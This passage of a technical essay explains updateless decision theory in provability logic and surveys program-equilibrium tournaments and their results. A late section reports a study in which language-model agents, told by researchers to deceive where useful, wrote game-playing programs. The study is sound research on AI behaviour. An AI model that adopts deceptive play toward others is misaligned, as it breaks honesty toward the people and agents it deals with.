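The agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. By the same argument, it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the universe runs it twice, once for each player.

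The agent one-boxes at world 0, so at world 1 it counts as provable that the agent one-boxes. This implies "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000", since a conditional with a false first half is true. The agent believes the conditional and two-boxes, contrary to the supposed proof. This happens only where PA or PA+1 is inconsistent, but it is useful because the column then contains both acts, so PA can't prove which one the agent will take.

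### The chicken rule

The 2011 version of the agent produced this effect on purpose:

```
Agent with the chicken rule
for each act:
    if PA proves "I do not take this act": take it
for each act:
    find a payoff u such that PA proves
        "if I take this act, the universe pays u"
take the act with the highest payoff found
```

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had worked out the rule earlier that year to deal with spurious counterfactuals, which are true but misleading statements about acts that an agent won't take. Suppose PA proved "if I one-box, the universe pays 42". PA also proves from the universe's code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Together these imply "I do not one-box". But then the first step would make the agent one-box, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it can't prove the first statement. The first step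 therefore never triggers, but including it stops PA from proving which acts the agent won't take.

This agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program halts and therefore whether a given statement has a proof. Slepnev had tried limiting the length of the proofs instead, but the limit was arbitrary.

Modal UDT has no separate chicken step because its search order has nearly the same effect. A proof that the agent won't take some act is also a proof that the act leads to the best outcome, and the agent checks the best outcome first. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that this search order doesn't exclude every spurious proof. In the game that pays 10 or 5, PA proves that the agent takes act 1, so it also proves "if I take act 2, the universe pays 10". This is harmless because the agent already gets 10 by taking act 1.

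Benson-Tilsen showed why the order matters. In one example, an agent with an oracle tries possible payoffs for each act in a known order and records the first one for which there is a proof. One act really pays 5 and the other 10. The agent tries 5 first for the act that pays 5, but 0 first for the act that pays 10.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the 10.
2. Then PA also proves "if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent records 0 for that act and 5 for the other, and takes the 5.
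3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that I won't take the 10, I won't take it".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the 10, and the agent takes the 5.

Trying the highest possible payoff first for every act, which amounts to playing chicken, is the only search order that guarantees agents of this type the best result in every such universe.

Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unattractive, since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could edit its code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any act it considers impossible may only raise the act's probability from zero to something infinitely small.

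Fallenstein found a worse problem. Suppose act 2 always pays 5. Act 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take act 1, in which case it pays 0. PA is sound, so any agent that actually takes act 1 gets 10. Modal UDT takes act 2:

| World | Does PA prove that the agent doesn't take act 1? | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 5 |
| all later worlds | no | 2 | 5 |

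The agent takes act 1 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent doesn't take act 1. The agent therefore gets 0 at every world where it takes act 1, and PA proves "if I take act 1, I get 0". The chicken rule gives the agent a world at which to evaluate an act it won't take, but PA is inconsistent at that world, and a problem can be written so that the evaluation is wrong.

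### Extensional problems and evil problems

That problem depends on what PA can prove about the agent, so one might dismiss it as unfair. The usual standard of fairness is that a problem should be extensional. Fallenstein gave this a precise meaning in 2015. A problem is provably extensional if the logic proves that any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

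where a and b describe the two agents' acts and P(a) and P(b) describe the outcomes. A problem that only runs the agent, and so mentions its act only outside boxes, always meets this condition. A problem that searches for proofs about the agent may not. An agent that simply takes act 1 and an agent that takes act 1 if PA is consistent both take act 1, but PA can prove this only for the first.

In 2012 a LessWrong contributor known as drnickbone gave an example suggesting that no decision theory does best on every extensional problem. Omega shows the agent ten boxes and lets it take one. Beforehand, Omega simulated a timeless agent on this problem several times and put the prize in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. A timeless agent therefore has at most a one in ten chance of winning, while any other agent can work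 out where the prize is and take it. The problem is extensional because the reward depends only on which box an agent takes, not on its decision theory.

Fallenstein turned this into a theorem about every decision theory T that can be written in provability logic, provided there are at least two acts and two outcomes:

```
Evil problem for T
work out which act T takes on this problem
if the agent takes the same act:
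    give the second-best outcome
else:
    give the best outcome
```

The definition refers to itself, but the fixed-point theorem shows that it has a solution. T always matches its own act, so it gets the second-best outcome, while a constant program that takes a different act gets the best one. The problem is provably extensional, because T's act is a fixed fact about the problem and the outcome depends only on whether the agent's act matches it. One could object that TrollBot judges a program by its behaviour in another match, but that objection does not apply to the evil problem.

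Christiano replied that the rival in such examples wins because it thinks for longer than T, which lets it compute what T will do. T can't compute this itself. If someone told T what the rival had decided, T could do equally well, so the rival isn't wiser than T and we can't blame T for losing.

The reply doesn't quite fit a constant program, which wins without any reasoning, though whoever picked the constant either got lucky or worked out T's act. Modal UDT's own evil problem supports Christiano's reading. With two acts, modal UDT's column is act 1, act 2, act 1, act 1 and so on, so PA+2 can prove that modal UDT takes act 1, although PA can't. If we leave the problem unchanged and enter a modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2, it proves that act 2 leads to the best outcome and takes it.

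Fallenstein also answered by asking what T would have gotten if T itself had acted differently. The problem would then have compared T with a T that also acted differently, and T would still have gotten the second-best outcome. By this standard T made no mistake, and the constant program's success is irrelevant because T could not have been that program.

### Optimality with a strong enough proof system

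Fallenstein proved that what happens with PA+2 is typical. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that makes modal UDT optimal on that problem once we add it to PA. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had first proved a version for agents with limited proof lengths. The proof without that limit has four steps:

1. In an extensional problem, each act leads to one particular outcome, whoever takes it. PA may be too weak to prove which outcome that is.
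2. Add a single axiom to PA that correctly lists the outcome of every act.
3. With this axiom, the agent can prove of a best act that it leads to the best outcome available. Its search therefore stops there, if it hasn't stopped already.
4. If the search stops earlier, the agent has found a proof that some act leads to an outcome at least as good, and it takes that act. The axiom is true, so the extended system is sound and the agent really gets that outcome.

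The axiom practically gives the agent the answer, so the theorem is less impressive than it sounds. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, which Christiano suggested. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove which act the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. This theorem formalizes Christiano's reply to the evil problems.

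According to a comment on that proof, Fallenstein and Herreshoff found a further simplification that removes the need for a specially written axiom. Every column in the tables settles on a value by some world n, and PA+n can then prove that value, so consistency axioms alone are enough. For any provably extensional problem, there is an n such that modal UDT with PA+n does as well as any agent can. The result also holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

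The size of n depends on the problem. No single n works for all problems because, for every n, the modal UDT that uses PA+n has its own evil problem. If the proof system must be chosen before the problem is known, there is no guarantee that it will work. Designers of modal agents had the same difficulty with WaitFairBot.

### When the other side predicts the agent

The optimality theorem covers problems in which the universe runs the agent. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, described these as "truly one-player" games and showed that nothing similar holds once the universe predicts the agent by searching for proofs. Their counterexample is a pair of problems, each with a good and a bad outcome:

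- In problem 1, the agent gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that it takes act 1.
- In problem 2, the agent gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that it takes act 2.

A constant program can win either problem by always taking the right act, but no modal decision theory wins both. If PA proves that an agent takes act 1, then the agent takes it at every world, including world 0. But a decision theory's formula mentions the universe only inside boxes, and every boxed statement is true at world 0, so the theory takes the same act there in both problems. If that is act 1, the theory loses problem 2, and if it is act 2, the theory loses problem 1.

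Christiano's reply doesn't answer this example, because more thinking time doesn't help here. Neither problem is extensional. For instance, an agent that takes act 1 for reasons PA can't verify loses problem 1, while a constant program that takes the same act wins it. One could exclude both problems as unfair for that reason, but the same rule would exclude opponents like FairBot, which respond to what PA can prove.

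Newcomb's problem with a predictor of this kind shows how much modal UDT loses. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program and ran it on this problem. It ended up taking its default act, whichever one they had given it. They had earlier proved something different on a whiteboard, and when the program disagreed they checked the proof and found a mistake in it. The table method gives the program's answer too:

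| World | First search that succeeds | Act | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "if I one-box, I get $1,001,000" | one-box | full |
| 1 | "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000" | two-box | full |
| 2 | "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000" | two-box | empty |
| 3 | "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000" | one-box | empty |
| all later worlds | none | default | empty |

Because the agent two-boxes at world 1, PA can't prove that it one-boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The same unpredictability earlier protected modal UDT from spurious proofs. Modal UDT gets $1,000 if its default is to two-box and nothing if its default is to one-box, while a constant one-boxer gets $1,000,000.

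The same thing happens against FairBot, which is this predictor with its moves renamed. FairBot can't prove that modal UDT cooperates, so it defects. Modal UDT then gets 1 if it defects by default and 0 if it cooperates by default, while FairBot and PrudentBot each get 2 against FairBot. So modal UDT, which comes closest to a general theory of choice, does worse against FairBot than two programs written just for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

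Researchers also tried an "escalating" modal UDT, which moves to a stronger proof system after each failed search. Its later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. It still does worse than a program that always takes the same action on some decision problems involving a predictor.

### Is modal UDT updateless?

LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT", because the algorithm fails on problems that updateless decision theory was supposed to solve. A more basic reason to question the name is that modal UDT has no input, whereas Dai's theory is updateless because of how its program S treats its input X. Benson-Tilsen notes in passing that Dai's agent chooses among policies, which are complete rules for what to do after each observation, while the agent in Slepnev's model chooses a single act.

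Expressing counterfactual mugging in this formalism requires choosing which universe program the agent reasons about. The program could run both results of the coin toss and return the average payoff, or it could start after the coin has landed tails.

| Universe program | If the agent pays | If the agent refuses | Modal UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| both results, averaged | $4,950 | $0 | pays |
| tails only | −$100 | $0 | refuses |

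The same algorithm acts like an updateless agent in the first row and like an agent that has updated on the coin in the second because of how a person wrote the universe program. None of the theorems about modal UDT addresses which program is the right one to use. They concern how an agent can work out the consequences of its choice, a question that also arises in evidential and timeless decision theory. LessWrong's entry likewise describes Dai's way of judging consequences as close to evidential decision theory. The difference is that Dai's agent doesn't condition on its observations.

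The formalism could represent observations by having the universe call the agent with an input, but it would then matter whether the agent chooses one act at a time or a whole policy. Dai's original agent, now known as UDT 1.0, chose the best output for the input it had received. The entry describes a case where this can go wrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. If UDT 1.0 expects the simulated agent to take the $10, it takes the $10 as well.

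Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the calculation. For each policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent follows f. The agent does all this before it looks at its input. It then receives X and returns whatever the best policy prescribes for X. In the coin example, "take $20 either way" is worth $20 and "take $10 either way" is worth $10, so UDT 1.1 takes the $20.

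The difference also shows up in provability logic. In Dai's own example, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and do best by giving different outputs. Suppose the universe runs modal UDT once with input 1 and once with input 2, and the payoff is 10 if one output is A and the other is B, and 0 otherwise. If the agent chooses each output separately, it searches on input 1 for a proof of "if I output A on input 1, the payoff is 10", and on input 2 for the corresponding proof. The game treats the two inputs alike, so both searches end the same way at world 0, then at world 1, and so on. The agent therefore gives the same output both times and gets 0. If the agent instead chooses among whole policies, PA can prove directly from the universe's code that "A on input 1, B on input 2" yields 10, and modal UDT gets the 10.

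When the acts are policies, the formalism can represent updateless choice and distinguish UDT 1.1 from UDT 1.0. It still doesn't test whether an agent should be updateless, because an agent that picks a policy before observing anything has no information to update on. A causal agent that chose its policy before Omega examined it would also pay in counterfactual mugging. Choosing policies also makes the search much longer. An agent with two acts and twenty possible observations has 2²⁰ policies, or just over a million, and modal UDT may have to search for a proof about each one for every outcome on its list.

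## Tournaments that were run and what decided the winners

LaVictoire imagined his tournament between decision theories. People have since run real contests between programs that read each other's code, and researchers have computed the results of other such contests. Apparently nobody has entered a program built as a causal, evidential, timeless or updateless agent. Entrants instead wrote rules directly for the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as copying the opponent's move or tossing a coin. A high score may reflect a good rule, the mix of opponents, the programmer's skill or luck.

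### The 2013 contest in Scheme

In the summer of 2013, Alex Mennen ran what was apparently the first tournament of this kind, on LessWrong. Each entry was a single function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each program played every other program once, with Howard's payoffs, and the highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

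Before the deadline, forum members discussed the program that Oesterheld analysed six years later as the ε-grounded FairBot. One member advised against relying on Löb's theorem, because an entry would then need a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and the opponent's prover.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists the scores of the 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and an entrant called THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. Sy's defected with 80 per cent probability and the other two with 50 per cent.

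Luck explains much of this result. Three people had entered programs that always cooperate, and these identical programs scored 24, 28 and 26. A reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day, and the order changed:

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | in practice, defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 |
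| Margaret Sy | defected 80 per cent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated its opponent and set a trap for other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| nshepperd | tried to test its opponent, but often crashed | 25 | 26.55 |
| three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |

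Sy's program fell to third place, and the two coin-tossers fell to sixth and seventh. The three CooperateBots now differed by only 0.06.

Sy's luck came mostly from her own program's random numbers. When an opponent simulates a random program, the simulation uses a different random draw from the match, so the move played in the match doesn't affect the opponent's move. Each defection therefore earns exactly 1 point more than cooperation would have. Sy's program would be expected to cooperate about four times in 20 matches, but according to a reader who went through the results, it cooperated only once. The chance of cooperating so rarely is about 7 per cent. The extra defections gained her about 3 points, most of the difference between her original score and her mean score.

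### The mix of opponents

The reruns remove most of the luck, but the averages still depend on which other programs entered. A program that always defects gets 1 point from each of its 20 opponents and 2 more from each one that cooperates, so Selbram's mean of 36.15 implies that about eight opponents cooperated with a defector. A CooperateBot gets 2 points from each opponent that cooperates and nothing from the others, so a mean of 26.1 implies that about 13 cooperated with it.

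Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation made about five more opponents cooperate, which gained 10 points, but it lost 1 point in each of the 20 matches. The switch would have raised the total score only if it had made more than ten more opponents cooperate. In a field where most programs copied their opponents, the CooperateBots would have beaten selbram's program. One person who entered a CooperateBot had simulated the contest beforehand, using strategies that others had described on the forum, and found that CooperateBot did fairly well.

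By the same arithmetic, Quinn's program probably beat selbram's because it cooperated with the three CooperateBots. Quinn's program gave up 3 points by doing so, but several entries cooperated with any program that cooperated with CooperateBot, as an example in the contest rules did. About seven of the other 17 opponents cooperated with Quinn's program and about five with selbram's, a difference worth about 4 points to Quinn.

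Nobody submitted DefectBot, but selbram's program played almost exactly as DefectBot would have, and it came second in the reruns. Although one reader joked that submitting DefectBot makes you a causal decision theorist, this result is no evidence for causal decision theory over its rivals. A timeless agent would also have defected against the CooperateBots and the coin-tossers, because their moves have no connection with its own.

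### Programming skill and guesses about rivals

Nshepperd submitted the entry most like the programs researchers had studied. It was supposed to cooperate if its opponent would cooperate in return. An earlier draft also included PrudentBot's second test, which checks that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Nshepperd removed this test because exploiting CooperateBots might provoke other programs to defect, then regretted removing it when three CooperateBots were entered. The test would have made little difference, because the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code. This bug, rather than the cooperation rule, explains the program's score of 25.

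Other entrants also had trouble turning an idea into a working program. HonoreDB cut part of an entry at the last moment because it didn't run properly on other systems. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway.

Several of the more careful entrants guessed wrongly about the field. Selbram wrote a program that copied its opponents' moves, with an extra check meant to make it defect against programs that didn't simulate properly. Selbram expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the check made the program defect against everyone. Quinn deliberately cooperated with CooperateBots, hoping that programs that tested for this would cooperate in return, and was irritated to meet three CooperateBots. Another entrant announced on the forum that their program would cooperate only with programs that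 cooperated with CooperateBot, but submitted one that defected against exactly those programs.

A reader later suggested that the best entry would have defected against programs that didn't read its code and played a strategy that was hard to exploit against the rest. This advice assumes that many entrants in the next tournament would again submit simple programs.

### What a prize for first place rewards

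Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before it defected. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 points instead of 1. Quinn expected such opponents to defect anyway and reasoned that he "might as well lower their score by 1". The delay couldn't raise Quinn's own score, and he would lose 2 points if the opponent would otherwise have cooperated. Quinn noticed later that this may have happened with HonoreDB's program, which timed out against his but had cooperated with selbram's.

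Oesterheld discusses this kind of incentive in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. A player who only wants points has no reason to give any up to lower someone else's score, but when only the ranking counts, it can be worth losing a little to make a rival lose more. Oesterheld guesses that this matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. Quinn's delay is an exception because it used the time limit rather than the moves of the game.

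Prizes for the top places also favor risky entries. In Oesterheld's example, a program that has a 10 per cent chance of scoring 100 and coming first, but otherwise scores 0, may be more attractive than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes in the middle. When each pair of programs plays only once, moving at random is an easy way to take this gamble.

Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove both problems, but it would also pay people just for entering. Oesterheld therefore proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it can't improve its rank by hurting an opponent. The split doesn't address risky entries, though, and each program meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its quality.

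### Programs of 240 characters

Isaac King later ran an iterated prisoner's dilemma contest on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. The rules and results are on the Manifold page *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*. Each entry was a JavaScript program of at most 240 characters, and traders bet on which one would win. Each program received its own code, its opponent's code, both programs' ID numbers and a function for running code.

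This contest used a repeated game, unlike Mennen's. Every program played every program, including itself, in a match of 1 to 100 rounds, and could see the earlier moves. The payoffs were again Howard's, and each match was scored by its average payoff per round, so longer matches earned no extra points.

People submitted 62 programs, but only 42 competed. The other 20, about a third, lost for reasons unrelated to strategy. King removed eight before the start, mostly for changing variables outside their own code. Another 12 failed during play, eight of them because of syntax errors. One entry returned 2, which was not a legal move.

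If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Only the winner, written by a user called Multicore, beat that total:

| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator | 85.5 | 1 |
| Benjamin Cosman's hard-coded responses | 80.0 | 2 |
| Daniel Filan's hard-coded responses | 76.7 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 66.2 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 26 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 42 |

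Multicore's program simulated what its opponent would do in the current round, and then in the next two rounds if Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate now and defect in both later rounds, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBot and other programs that ignored what their opponents did, and cooperated with programs that would punish a defection. During the simulations, it gave the opponent a tit-for-tat program's code instead of its own, so the two programs couldn't simulate each other forever.

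Some entries tried to detect when they were being simulated by checking for traces of the function King supplied for running code. Multicore got around this by fitting a separate version of that function into the 240 characters, which another entrant had assumed was not enough room.

Luck mattered much less here than in 2013. Multicore ran the tournament 100 times, and the simulator came first on average. The other entries did affect the scores, because some cooperated only with programs that had particular ID numbers. Four of these cooperated with Multicore's program, though Multicore hadn't arranged it. One of their authors, roma, had submitted three such programs to help an entry that seemed likely to win and profit by betting on it. An opponent like this can give 3 points to a program it cooperates with and about 1 to a program it defects against, so the four could have added up to 8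 points to Multicore's score. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without them.

Tit-for-tat never reads its opponent's code, so the 19 points between it and the winner are a rough measure of how much reading code helped against this field. But the programs could retaliate in later rounds, so the contest is little evidence of whether reading code lets programs cooperate when they meet only once.

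### Eight programs with proved outcomes

After the 2013 contest, a reader complained that the result depended too heavily on which programs were entered and suggested running several generations, so that programs would increasingly face successful opponents. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues did something similar with a library of eight programs. They proved how each match ends when proof budgets are large, instead of running the programs, so luck and programming errors don't affect the results.

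The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that work by simulation. TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. The other three come from the 2013 contest:

- DBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

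Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. In the table below, each cell gives the row program's move and then the column program's. The last column gives the row program's total payoff, which would be its score in a tournament.

| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
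| **CooperateBot** | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CC | 7 |
| **DefectBot** | DC | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 6 |
| **TitForTatBot** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | 13 |
| **DBot** | DC | CD | CD | DD | CD | CD | CD* | CC | 0 |
| **OBot** | CC | DD | DC | DC | DD | DC | DD | DD | 11 |
| **EBot** | DC | DD | CD | DC | CD | CC | CD* | CC | 7 |
| **DUPOC** | CC | DD | CC | DC* | DD | DC* | CC | DC | 15 |
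| **CUPOD** | CC | DD | CC | CC | DD | CC | CD | DD | 7 |

DUPOC has the highest total, but its lead depends on the starred results, its matches with DBot and EBot. To cooperate in these matches, DUPOC needs a short proof that its own search against DefectBot fails, which raises the bounded consistency problem again. The table assumes no such proof exists. If one does, both matches end in mutual cooperation, and DUPOC's total falls to 13, tying it with TitForTatBot.

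Duclaux and colleagues were less interested in totals than in equilibria. They let each submitter choose a program at random, with any probabilities, and looked for pairs of choices from which neither submitter would gain by switching to something else in the library. The equilibria form three families:

| Outcome | Programs that a submitter may choose | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| always mutual cooperation | DUPOC alone, or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
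| mutual cooperation with probability 11/18 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 1.5 |
| always mutual defection | DefectBot alone, or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0 |

DUPOC appears with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. Suppose a submitter chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DUPOC with probability d. Two programs could tempt the other submitter to switch:

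1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the others, so its expected payoff is 3c. To keep this from exceeding 2, c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC, so its expected payoff is 2c + 3t. Since c, t and d add up to 1, this stays at or below 2 only if t is at most 2d.

DUPOC's probability is lowest when c is 2/3, t is 2/9 and d is 1/9. TitForTatBot can deter DefectBot, but only DUPOC can deter OBot without giving up cooperation.

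DUPOC has this role because it is the only program in the library that cooperates with its own copy and that no other program exploits. This depends on which programs the library includes. In a larger library with CIMCIC, a pair of CIMCICs is also a fully cooperative equilibrium, so neither submitter needs DUPOC.

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this standard model of evolution, a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population's average. They started from 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in all 1,000, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955. Once only these three programs are left, they all earn 2, so their shares stop changing.

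The result changed a little when the researchers added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one target. One defects only against DUPOC's exact text. It gives DefectBot 3 points and DUPOC none, which helps defectors and holds back the program that would replace them. With these additions, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. After the researchers also added CIMCIC and DIMDID, every population cooperated again, because the program that defects against DUPOC cooperates with CIMCIC. In the original library, if the starred matches instead end in mutual cooperation, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation.

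Evolution can only spread programs already in the population, and every simulation started with some DUPOC. The simulations are therefore good evidence that DUPOC would spread if people submitted it, but not that people would submit it. In the 2013 contest, which real programmers entered, no program appears to have searched for proofs.

### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write the entries, so researchers can study many more programs than people would submit. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against CooperateBot.

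The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers had removed the comments and strategy names, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used random numbers.

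The task is easier than the one a program faces in a tournament. CooperateBot doesn't read code, so the model only has to follow one program's steps. To predict an opponent's move against its own program, the model would also have to work out the result of the opponent's analysis of that program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play each other. Each run had ten stages. At every stage, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one and see the results of the last stage. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid, gain 1 point for each coin they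 take of their own color and lose 2 whenever the opponent takes one.

The agents differed only in their instructions. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Agents of every kind generally scored best against the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other by rewriting their programs between stages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which responds to earlier moves without reading code. In the Coin Game, they became more complicated for most of the run. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move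 with the best result.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the average scores of the three kinds of agent. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, and which one won depended on the starting mix.

The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation only shows that agents with one set of instructions can't profitably replace agents with another. A program equilibrium has to withstand every other program, and nobody searched for a program that would beat the ones the agents had written. The scores also don't compare decision theories. An instruction to avoid deception specifies which strategies are acceptable, but not how to judge what would happen if the agent chose differently. The paper lists other limits,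 including that the models' training data probably included a great deal about tit-for-tat. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a similar idea at about the same time. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, they gave o4-mini the code of one player's program and asked it to write the best reply for the other player. The model revised its program using error messages and scores, and then the players switched roles. In three small coordination games, in which both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game about gathering food on a grid, some runs came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later steps.

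Even in the small games, success may have depended little on reading code. In one of them, the best outcome gives each player 11, and other pairs of moves give 7, 6, 5, 0 or −30. If the players start at 5 and take turns making the best reply, they move to 6 and then to 7, where neither can improve alone. The programs reached 11 immediately, so the model had probably picked out the best outcome from the payoff table.

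These experiments also lack the defining feature of a program game, which is that each program receives the other's code when it runs. Only the language model reads the opponent's code, while it writes its own program. If one player switches programs, the other player's program makes the same moves as before until the model rewrites it. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, two such programs would have no way to deter defection.

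## The choice of a program and the choices a program makes

In a program game, a submitter chooses a program, which then chooses a move. Program equilibrium is just Nash equilibrium among submitters. A causal decision theorist who enters a program game has good reason to submit FairBot, because the opponent's program will read it and respond. FairBot's success is therefore not evidence against causal decision theory, even though the theory recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* notes that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium, although the mutual cooperation it produces is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

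### One payoff table at both levels

The table below gives player 1's payoff against three possible opponents. In the first two rows, player 1 changes only their move, and the opponent's move stays the same. These rows assume that FairBot cooperates, as it does against another FairBot. In the last three rows, player 1 changes programs, and the opponent's program reads the new one.

| Player 1's option | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
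|---|---|---|---|
| **Move:** cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Move:** defect | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Program:** submit CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Program:** submit DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Program:** submit FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting as a move earns one point more than cooperating in every column. Submitting DefectBot earns the same payoffs as that move except in the last column, where the payoff falls from 3 to 1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot.

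FairBot earns 2 against itself and DefectBot earns only 1 against FairBot, so causal decision theory can recommend submitting FairBot. Let c, d and f be the probabilities that the opponent enters CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. The expected payoff is 2c + d + 2f for submitting FairBot and 3c + d + f for submitting DefectBot, so FairBot is better whenever f is greater than c. If PrudentBot is also available, the causal submitter doesn't need to estimate these probabilities, because PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against each of the four programs.

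*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) treats submission in general this way. Each program is a commitment to act in a way that depends on the other programs, and each submitter picks the program with the highest expected utility given their beliefs. This doesn't guarantee a good result. In bargaining problems, each submitter may be so confident that the other will give way that their programs make incompatible demands.

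A causal decision theorist and a timeless decision theorist can therefore submit the same program for different reasons. FairBot's score shows that being committed to conditional cooperation is advantageous, which causal decision theorists never denied.

### Commitment and rational action

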